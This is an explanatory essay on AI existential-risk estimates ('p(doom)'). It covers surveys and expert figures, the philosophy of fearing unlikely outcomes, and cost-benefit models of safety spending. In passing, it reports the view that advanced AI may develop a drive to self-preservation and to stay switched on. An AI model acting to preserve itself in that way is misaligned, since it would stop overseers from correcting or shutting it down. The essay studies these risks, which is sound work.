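# Concern about AI existential risk without a high probability of doom

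## What a probability of doom measures and who holds which estimate

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. AI researchers and executives have given figures from almost zero to above 99%. Many people who want strong action on AI think catastrophe is unlikely, although P(doom) is often treated as a measure of worry and people often assume that anyone who wants such action must have a high estimate.

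The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

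Within two hours of Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he rated the risk from today's models as "low", according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

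Whether 10% is high depends on the outcome, since a probability that is low for rain would be intolerable for a bridge collapse. Even if Hubinger had written 1%, that might not have been a reason to relax.

### What goes into the number

P(doom) is a credence, which is a person's confidence that something is true, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. It is not a measured frequency, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence. Some people object to putting any number on such an event. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field of neural networks, gives an estimate but calls all such estimates wild guesses.

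Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000, with nothing gained or lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus $10. In a world of 8 billion people, counting only deaths, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 10% chance means 800 million. People disagree about whether expected value should settle what anyone does, but it explains why an unlikely outcome can still be important.

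A p(doom) means little unless the person giving it specifies the event, the period, and the assumptions about how governments and companies respond. Hubinger specified the first two, the death of all humans within ten years, but both soon changed as others repeated his estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated the figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Shendruk may have conflated the estimate with Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", from a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "greater than" from the estimate and added "without proper safeguards". The added condition matters most, because it makes the forecast apply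 only if nobody acts.

The example of Ines, an invented person with settled opinions about AI, shows how much these choices can change the number. She thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will soon adopt binding safety rules, and she holds the following credences.

| Event | Period | If no rules come | If rules come | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | by 2036 | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
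| Extinction | by 2100 | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | by 2036 | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | by 2100 | 20% | 6% | 13% |

Ines can truthfully give her p(doom) as 1% or as 20% without changing her mind about anything, so a journalist who met her twice might mistakenly report that her views had changed.

The columns headed "if" hold conditional estimates: probabilities of catastrophe given that something else happens. The last column holds unconditional ones, which average over everything she thinks might happen, weighted by how likely she thinks it:

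P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | rules) × P(rules) + P(catastrophe | no rules) × P(no rules)

For the bottom row, that is 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.13. She could also estimate the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds superintelligence. If she thinks there is a 65% chance that someone builds it by 2100, and that all the danger comes from it, then her overall estimate of 13% corresponds to a conditional estimate of 20%.

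An unconditional estimate therefore depends partly on how the person making it expects other people to behave. Suppose Ines hears encouraging news from the legislature and raises her estimate of the chance of binding rules from 50% to 95%. Her overall p(doom) falls from 13% to 6.7%, although she thinks the technology is exactly as dangerous as before. If legislators then dropped the bill because of her 6.7% estimate, it would rise to 20%. People can have a low p(doom) because they think AI poses little danger, or because they think it is dangerous but expect people to deal with it, and only the first is a reason to do less.

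The gap between her two conditional estimates, 20% and 6%, is at best a rough approximation of the rules' risk reduction, the amount by which adopting them would lower the probability of catastrophe. Governments might adopt rules mainly in futures where an early accident has frightened them, and those futures could be more dangerous than average to begin with.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few surveys that ask for estimates in this form. It put 24 kinds of AI risk to 272 experts in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. The questions, published by MIT FutureTech, began "Assuming Business as Usual", and panellists spread 100 points across five levels of harm for the years 2025 to 2030. With no new precautions,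 they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic". With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, but none fell below 5%. These experts therefore think that ordinary precautions would reduce the risks a good deal but still leave substantial risk.

These estimates are not p(doom), because Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding up their estimates would count some harms more than once.

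### The spread of estimates

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. One version of their question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of these respondents answered 5% or less, but a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean.

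The wording of the questions had some odd effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% when the question set a limit of 100 years. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger within the century or they paid the period little attention. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, in 2022, the median was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similar outcome, but 10% when the question named loss of control over AI as the cause. These medians are inconsistent, because one cause of a disaster cannot be more probable than the disaster from all causes combined. Naming the cause probably made it easier to imagine, and the difference of five percentage points may reflect no more than that.

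Hubinger's 10% is above the 2023 median but not unusual. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The lower figure comes from a question that asked them to suppose AI already outperformed humans at every task. But the researchers were mostly judging a broader event over a longer period, while Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, so he must be more worried than a survey respondent who gave the same number.

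More recent figures come from other kinds of sources, and they vary. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the 2023 question with the word "unimpeded" added, and their answers averaged 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons for the difference from the 2023 result: people who attend such an event are not a random sample, the answers were given as ranges, and AI had advanced in the meantime. How much the added word contributed is unknown.

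Forecasters tend to give lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting competition, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, takes its predictions from AI systems. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the predicted chance of AI killing about a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction would have to be even less likely, since an event that kills everyone also kills a billion people. Based on these forecasts, Hubinger's estimate looks far too high, at least for the next few years.

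*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question and arrived at an estimate of 10%. Counting these answers as 241 more expert opinions would be a mistake, because the models learned from what people have written, including these same surveys.

Individuals spread out much further than the averages do.

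| Person | Estimate | Stated or listed |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% | August 2025 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% | August 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | November 2025 |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | 2023 |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | August 2025 |
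| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 95% | August 2025 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | September 2026 |

The August 2025 entries come from the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, though some are based on older statements. The estimates for Hinton and Yampolskiy come from Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and those for Amodei and Bengio come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). These people were not all answering the same question. Amodei was describing something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive. Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. The 2025 list puts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. Chivers (2026),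 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that after Coxon's resignation Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Those two statements don't show whether his estimate has gone up or down.

Definitions cannot account for all of this. No choice of event or period will reconcile 0.01% with 99.99%.

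### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive towards self-preservation without anyone putting it there. Someone who held one belief in a cluster tended to hold the others, which suggests that much of the dispute over p(doom) is about whether AI will be a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

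The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts better is the place to start. That may be right, but the correlation would look the same if people who already worried about AI were more likely to read about it. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and nine in ten of the people Field wrote to did not answer.

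Two of his results bear directly on Hubinger's 10%. About 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

### Two views of a small number

Concern here means treating a possible harm as a reason for attention and action, whether or not one feels distress. People disagree about how concern should depend on p(doom).

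On the first view, concern about AI catastrophe is justified only if the estimate is high. Anyone who wants to halt a valuable technology must show that disaster is likely, and lowering the figure from 10% to 1% would more or less end the argument. One serious reason for this view is that attention is scarce. Harford complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. The AI forecasters he cites put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, with AI accounting for less than 5%, so on their figures a good part of the danger comes from other causes. Another reason is that if every remote possibility of ruin justified drastic measures, there would be no end to the measures.

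On the second view, a few percent is enough, and perhaps much less, because the loss would be so large and irreversible. Going from 10% to 1% might change how much precaution is justified, but some still would be. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that fits this view. They called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and gave no probability. Governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without first establishing that either is likely this decade.

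## Whether being worried requires believing that it will happen

A patient who is told that a lump has a 5% chance of being malignant books a biopsy and may sleep badly until the result arrives, without concluding that she has cancer. If a friend told her that she had no reason to worry because she didn't really believe she had cancer, she would think the friend had misunderstood something. People often make the same mistake in arguments about AI, partly because they use "worried" and "believe" for several different states of mind.

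### Five states of mind

The patient's credence that the lump is malignant is 5%. She would have an outright belief that she had cancer if she took it to be true and relied on it in her other plans, for instance by arranging a year off work. She shows concern by acting on the possibility and booking the biopsy. Fear is an emotion, which might make her heart race or keep her awake. She prioritizes the lump if she gives it time or money ahead of her other problems. Whether she should do so depends on what those problems are, since a kitchen fire, for example, would be more urgent.

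| Case | Credence in the harm | Believes it will happen | Concerned | Afraid | Puts it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lump that may be malignant | 5% | no | yes | often | usually |
| A smoke alarm at night | low, after several false alarms | no | yes | yes | for a few minutes |
| Insuring a house against fire | well under 1% a year | no | yes | no | no |
| One round of Russian roulette | 1 in 6, about 17% | no | yes | nearly always | yes |

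The homeowner pays her premium and forgets about it, so she is concerned but not afraid. Someone who wakes to a smoke alarm is afraid before she has worked out how likely a fire is, and she may still be shaking after she has traced the noise to a failing battery. The philosopher Kathleen Stock discusses a similar example, in which a visitor to the CN Tower in Toronto is afraid as she walks across its glass floor, although she believes it is safe. A person who refuses to play Russian roulette thinks she would probably survive, and a drunk who accepts may think survival just as likely and feel no fear.

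Having a high credence in something is different from believing it. The owner of a lottery ticket may be 99.9999% confident that it will lose, but she keeps it until the draw. She would presumably throw it away if she simply took it to be worthless.

Everyday English makes worry and belief easy to confuse. *Fear or fear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "I'm concerned that X" can report either a feeling or a judgement that something bad may be true. If someone known to be anxious mentions that the shoe rack may be too small, her friends may think she is panicking. The word "believe" can also mislead. Hubinger earnestly believes that AI could kill everyone and puts the chance above 10%, but that is far from believing that it will.

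Some experts in Field's survey thought the risks were overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned about them. These views are consistent if people can be concerned about an outcome without assigning it a high probability.

### Fearing that something is so

In *A Causal Theory of Experiential Fear* (1988), Wayne Davis distinguished being afraid from being afraid that something is the case. People can be afraid that it will rain without being in a state of fear. A driver may brake gently because he is afraid that he might have a collision at his present speed, but his pulse need not change. Davis held that the state of fear occurs when a fear that something will come to harm is present in the mind and directly causes involuntary arousal and unhappiness. The driver is a good example of concern because he is afraid that he might have a collision but is not in a state of fear.

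Robert Gordon's *The Structure of Emotions* (1987) gives the best-known conditions for fearing that something is so. Hansberg's *Miedo e incertidumbre* ("Fear and Uncertainty", 1994) sets them out and criticises them. Gordon sorted emotions by what they require a person to know. A person can regret that her team lost only if she knows that it lost, and anger and pride also require knowledge. But she can hope or fear that it lost only while she does not know whether it did. Benton's *Epistemological Aspects of Hope* (2019) finds support for this in ordinary speech, where "They lost, and I regret it" sounds normal but "They lost, and I fear that they did" does not.

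Gordon gives two conditions for fear. The person must wish the thing were not so, and she must be uncertain whether it is. She need not believe it or think it probable, as long as she thinks there is some possibility of it, however slight.

1. A person can fear that something will happen only if she wishes it would not and is unsure whether it will.
2. To be unsure, she must think it possible, but she need not think it likely or believe that it will happen.
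3. Fear requires nothing more of her credence than that.
4. So she can fear it at any credence short of certainty, including a low one.
5. If she became certain that it would happen, she could no longer fear that it would, and an emotion such as dread or grief would replace the fear.

Ordinary cases support the third premise. Fritz's *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment* gives the example of a soldier who worries about serious injury even though her evidence makes it much less than 50% likely. Her worry is fitting, meaning that it suits her situation, whether or not it does her any good. Fritz notes that other emotions need stronger evidence. For example, it is hasty to resent a colleague who is only 50% likely to have wronged you.

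Gordon also separated two kinds of reason for fear. A woman who fears that a burglar has got in may have heard strange noises, which give her a reason to think it possible, and she may own jewels, which give her a reason to mind. The noises only have to stop her from being sure that there is no burglar, not convince her that there is one. If Gordon is right, a critic who wants to give people a reason to stop worrying that AI will kill everyone has to show that they can safely rule it out. Saying that nobody has shown it will happen is not enough.

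Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, describes anxiety as an unpleasant response to "problematic uncertainty", in which a person faces a possible threat or a hard choice and does not know how it will turn out. Its function, he suggests, is to make people cautious and prompt them to look for information. One of his examples is the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who after more than 400 brain operations still gets anxious when deciding whether to cut out more of a tumour, and who treats growing anxiety as a signal to stop. Kurth also thinks a lack of anxiety can be a failing. In his example, someone whose mother has Alzheimer's disease and has always been terrified of nursing homes would be disturbingly detached from the decision if they could move her into one without any unease.

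On Kurth's account, worry is part of what makes people find out whether something is dangerous, so people who say they will start worrying once somebody has proved that AI is dangerous have the order backwards.

Worry can be reasonable even when the outcome is already settled, as long as the person doesn't know what it is. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, imagines an investor whose phone battery dies just as his broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed. His money is already either gone or safe, but he has good reason to be afraid because he doesn't know which. Blatter concludes that fear is warranted when a person's evidence justifies some credence, above zero and below one, that harm will come or has come. Similarly, it may already be settled whether the methods researchers are now developing will control superintelligence, but nobody knows the answer, so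 people still have reason to worry.

### Fear of what is certain

Hansberg rejects the claim that fear needs uncertainty. She describes a captain whose code of honour makes him go down with his ship. He knows he is about to die, and he is afraid. In another example, Clara is about to have a painful treatment without anaesthetic. She has had it before, and she is terrified because she is certain it will hurt. Everyone knows they will die, and plenty of people seem to fear it.

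Gordon answered that such people are in a "state of fear", an arousal to flee that humans share with other animals, and that this differs from fearing that something is so. Hansberg calls the distinction ad hoc because Gordon never described the state independently, so any fear that doesn't fit his theory can be assigned to it. She has a point, since Clara would probably feel much the same before a treatment that only might hurt.

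A better reply is that even a certain harm usually brings uncertain ones with it. Fritz says that a man who is certain he will lose his house can mourn it but not worry about losing it, though he can still worry about finding somewhere else to live. Similarly, someone certain that AI will kill everyone could worry about how soon it will happen or how much people will suffer. This reply works less well for Clara, who knows exactly what will happen. Blatter suggests that dread, terror or despair fits a guaranteed future harm better than fear does, but he admits that the case is controversial. The disagreement may be partly about which word to use.

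These examples do not support the view that worry about AI requires a belief in doom. If Hansberg is right, people can fear an outcome they are certain of, but people with low credences can still fear it too. Showing that worry requires belief would take a case in which someone has good grounds for giving a terrible outcome a 5% chance and is mistaken to worry simply because 5% is too low. The example of the patient with the lump suggests that such cases will be hard to find.

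Hansberg mentions people who fear common spiders despite being sure they are harmless. Milona argues in *Does Hope Require Belief?* that hope can persist in a similarly stubborn way, which casts doubt on the usual assumption that hoping for something involves a belief about its prospects. So people can probably feel fear or hope without thinking the outcome is possible. But evidence still affects whether a fear is reasonable. Magalotti and Kriegel, in *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality*, contrast a justified fear of an onrushing truck with an unjustified fear of a peanut rolling across the floor.

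Worry therefore seems to stop being fitting when an outcome is unlikely enough. Fritz imagines a baseball fan who keeps worrying that his team will miss the playoffs after every reliable source has confirmed its place. All those sources could in theory be wrong, but his worry no longer makes sense. Fritz puts the limit at the point where it stops being rational to keep an open mind. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% may well be under that limit, and anyone who has good grounds for a figure that low can reasonably decline to worry. Someone who puts the probability at 5% can't decline to worry for the same reason without first showing that LeCun's figure is right.

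### How credence relates to belief

Philosophers disagree about what outright belief adds to a credence. The simplest theory, called the Lockean view after John Locke, is that it adds nothing, and believing something is just having a credence in it above some threshold, such as 90%. Ines, whose estimates appear earlier, gives extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, and so gives a 95% chance that it won't happen. On the Lockean view with a 90% threshold, she believes that AI will not wipe out humanity this century.

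Lotteries cause problems for the theory that belief is just confidence above some threshold. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. For each ticket, a rational person is 99.9999% confident that it will lose. On this theory, she believes of every ticket that it will lose, although she knows that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a bigger lottery brings the problem back. People also don't seem to apply a threshold in practice. A ticket's owner may hesitate to say outright that it will lose, but she believes the shop closes at nine because of a notice on the door, even though such notices are wrong far more often than one time in a million.

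Other philosophers therefore treat belief as a separate state, which closes a question so that a person can stop calculating. Fritz mentions the popular idea that beliefs simplify reasoning for people, who have limited mental capacity. A commuter who believes that a bridge is safe does not work out the odds of collapse every morning. On this theory, raising the stakes can reopen a question. Fritz discusses Jessica Brown's example of Liz, who knows she was born in England and accepts a bet in which she wins £1 if she was born there and loses her home if she was not. He thinks she could then rationally start to take seriously the possibility that her parents lied to her.

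Someone who says "I do not think AI will kill us, but I am worried that it might" may mean by the first half only that she has no settled belief that AI will kill us, in which case the two halves don't appear to conflict. More often she means that she thinks it will not. The sentence is still consistent on Gordon's conditions, because thinking that something will not happen is different from being certain of it. Ines could say it truthfully at 95% confidence in survival. Fritz's condition is stricter, since her worry is fitting only if she could also rationally keep an open mind, but with human extinction at stake she has at least as good a reason to do so as Liz has.

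"I know that AI will not kill us, but I am worried that it might" is much harder to defend. Benton finds that knowledge clashes with hope in the same way, and he points out a puzzle. Most philosophers think that people can know something even if there is a small chance they are wrong. But if any chance of a bad outcome made fear fitting, people could know that they were safe and still fittingly fear that they weren't. One solution is that a person who knows something has no chance of being wrong about it. Another is Fritz's lower limit, which seems more believable because it allows that people can know ordinary facts without being infallible.

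### How strong the worry should be

An emotion can fit a situation and still be too strong or too weak for it. One standard is that the strength of worry should follow the probability of the harm. If a doctor revises a patient's chance of cancer from 5% to 1%, she should worry less, and a vivid account of dying from cancer should not make her worry more, because it does not make cancer more likely. This standard is a good defence against frightening stories, including the many about AI. But it works only for comparing different chances of the same harm, since it implies that the patient should worry equally about a 5% chance of cancer and a 5% chance of a cold.

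Multiplying the probability by the size of the loss solves that problem. Muir and Greenberg (2020), in a guide to coping with anxious thoughts, suggest estimating the expected value of the situation one is afraid of. This standard explains why people insure houses against fires they do not expect, and why a sane person would not play Russian roulette for a small prize. But feelings cannot follow it, because nobody can be 80 million times as afraid of 80 million expected deaths as of one. And as Fritz says, far more things merit an emotional response than anyone can respond to.

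The argument that whether worry is appropriate depends on what a person can do starts from Kurth's account, in which anxiety exists to make people take precautions and gather information. If that is right, anxiety achieves little where neither would help, and it can also do harm. Kurth quotes a research review that found anxiety "predominantly harmful to task performance" when people are being evaluated. But a father waiting outside an operating theatre can do nothing for his child, and it would be strange to tell him that his worry was a mistake. Fritz separates whether an emotion fits from whether it is useful, and a lack of control seems to bear mainly on usefulness. The father's lack of control gives him a reason to distract himself if he can, but it doesn't make the operation any safer. Fritz allows that, to fit, worry may also have to relate in some way to a person's current decisions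 or projects.

Fear, concern and priorities can be held to different standards. Fear should respond to both probability and severity, but it cannot rise in proportion to the expected loss and does not need to. Concern can follow the expected loss more closely, because budgets and precautions can grow with the stakes. Priorities have to depend on what a person can do, since effort is wasted on a danger that nobody can reduce. An engineer at an AI company and a nurse on night shifts might both put the chance of extinction at 5%, and both might reasonably be afraid. But the engineer probably has more opportunities to reduce the danger, and so more reason to prioritize it.

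## Why a small probability can justify large precautions

People who think an AI catastrophe unlikely but still want costly precautions usually rely on an argument with four premises.

1. The probability of catastrophe is not negligible.
2. The loss would be vast.
3. Some available action would lower the probability.
4. That action costs less than the expected loss it removes.

If all four are true, the action is worth taking even when catastrophe is unlikely. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, and so would cutting it from 90% to 89.9%. The size of the risk matters mainly because it limits how much a precaution can reduce it. A risk of 0.1%, for example, can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

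One essayist, who puts the chance that AI dooms humanity within 15 years at 2.76%, has estimated in dollars what reducing the risk is worth. The world produces about $100 trillion of goods and services a year and will probably produce at least ten times as much a century from now, so the essayist values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion) or more. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $1 trillion. The essayist concludes that even someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should be willing to pay $1 trillion to fight it.

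That follows only if the trillion dollars removes the entire risk. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be worth $100 billion and the world would have overpaid tenfold. But $1 quadrillion is a low value to place on survival. It comes to $125,000 for each person alive, whereas US government agencies use about $10 million per life when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost.

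The essayist also has reasons that don't depend on this calculation. One is that the public distrusts AI and will probably demand regulation once AI starts taking jobs, so people who like the technology should help write the rules even if the risk of extinction is zero. Another is that too much caution would sacrifice some innovation, a finite loss, while too little could cause a "near-infinite" one. But a truly infinite loss would justify any sacrifice, however small its probability. Putting a finite price on survival avoids this problem, and economists have a standard way to set one.

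### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend on making advanced AI safer. He assumes that someone will develop the technology and leaves aside whether anyone should. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, although he sees little sign that 4% was the right amount.

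In his model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. After a period of about ten years, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. Its probability, δ(x), falls as x rises. V is the wellbeing that survivors can expect over the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

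where u(c) is the wellbeing she gets from consumption now. At the best choice, one more dollar would do equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. On the left is the wellbeing from consuming one more dollar, and on the right is the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges it to give s, the share of income that goes on safety:

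s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes at least 0.01%, which would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The value of life is the $10 million figure divided by average annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives roughly 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP, or about $500 billion a year in the United States.

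The full model replaces the assumed effectiveness with a formula for how spending reduces risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here N is the number of people, which Jones sets to 1, and α is the effectiveness of each unit of spending. The curve falls steeply at first, then flattens, because the cheapest reductions come first.

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | risk of extinction with no spending | 1% |
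| φ | share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 0.5 |
| ξ | share of that removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| V/u′(y) | value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 |
| T | years until the catastrophe happens or doesn't | 10 |
| θ | how fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 |
| β | discount factor, at about 1% a year | 0.99^T |
| W_F | value placed on future generations | 0 |

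The value of α follows from ξ and T, since αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is 6.93 at baseline. The best level of spending then satisfies Jones's equation (6):

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ × βV/u′(c)

He scales the value of life down from 180 to 135, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the decade ends, and discounting reduces it again to about 122. With income set to 1, the equation becomes

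e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ₀ × (1 − s)²

Jones reports the answers for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The other rows below come from solving the same equation.

| Risk with no spending | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 32.6% |
| 10% | 39.5% |
| 90% | 59.6% |

Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar does more good as ordinary consumption. Above about 0.5%, each doubling of the risk adds roughly seven percentage points of GDP to the best amount. A tenfold increase in the risk, from 1% to 10%, multiplies spending by only two and a half. This is because the cheap ways to reduce the risk run out, and because giving up another dollar hurts more as people get poorer. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 10% would both want a very large programme, while two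 people who put it at 0.1% and 0.5% would disagree about whether to have one at all.

The amounts are less reliable than this pattern because the model appears to contain a mistake in its units. Its equation measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it lasted one year. On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable half of a 1% risk, or 0.25 percentage points. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.3 years of GDP, far less than the year's GDP spent on it. Yet the model's answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in all, for a reduction worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

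Counting all ten years divides the right-hand side of the equation by ten, so each level of spending in the table would require ten times the risk listed beside it. Spending would be zero below a risk of about 2.4%, including at Jones's baseline of 1%. It would reach 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. The rough estimate of 1.8% of GDP would shrink to 0.18%, or about $50 billion a year. It would stay above zero because it assumes that spending is equally effective at any level.

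So on Jones's assumptions, a 1% risk does not justify spending a sixth of GDP, and may not justify spending anything. But he makes a pessimistic assumption about how much spending can reduce the risk. In his baseline, about $28 trillion lowers it by a quarter of a percentage point, and the first few billion dollars might reduce it by much more per dollar.

### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

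*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, starts from particular measures and their prices. It responds to longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-run future and often argue for preventing extinction because of the enormous number of people who could then live. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would have governments impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They argue that the methods governments already use for road safety and pollution are enough to justify spending on prevention.

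Those methods rely on the value of a statistical life. To estimate it, officials look at how much extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs, or ask people what they would pay to be slightly safer. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range starting at about $7 million.

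Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. They calculate from these that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

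Their calculation has four steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

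The package passes the test even with the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate in the official ranges. The weak point is the assumption that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a large set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but both figures are judgements rather than measurements.

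The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the total could pass the test even if the AI money were wasted. But we can also apply the same prices to AI alone. If cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion pays for itself by cutting it by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI this decade at 1% would need to think the money removes about 0.15% of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would need to think the money removes 1.5% of it, which is harder to believe but not absurd. At the rate Jones assumes, the same $10 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about 1 in 800,000, and the spending would fail the test.

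### Whether the money works and what else it could buy

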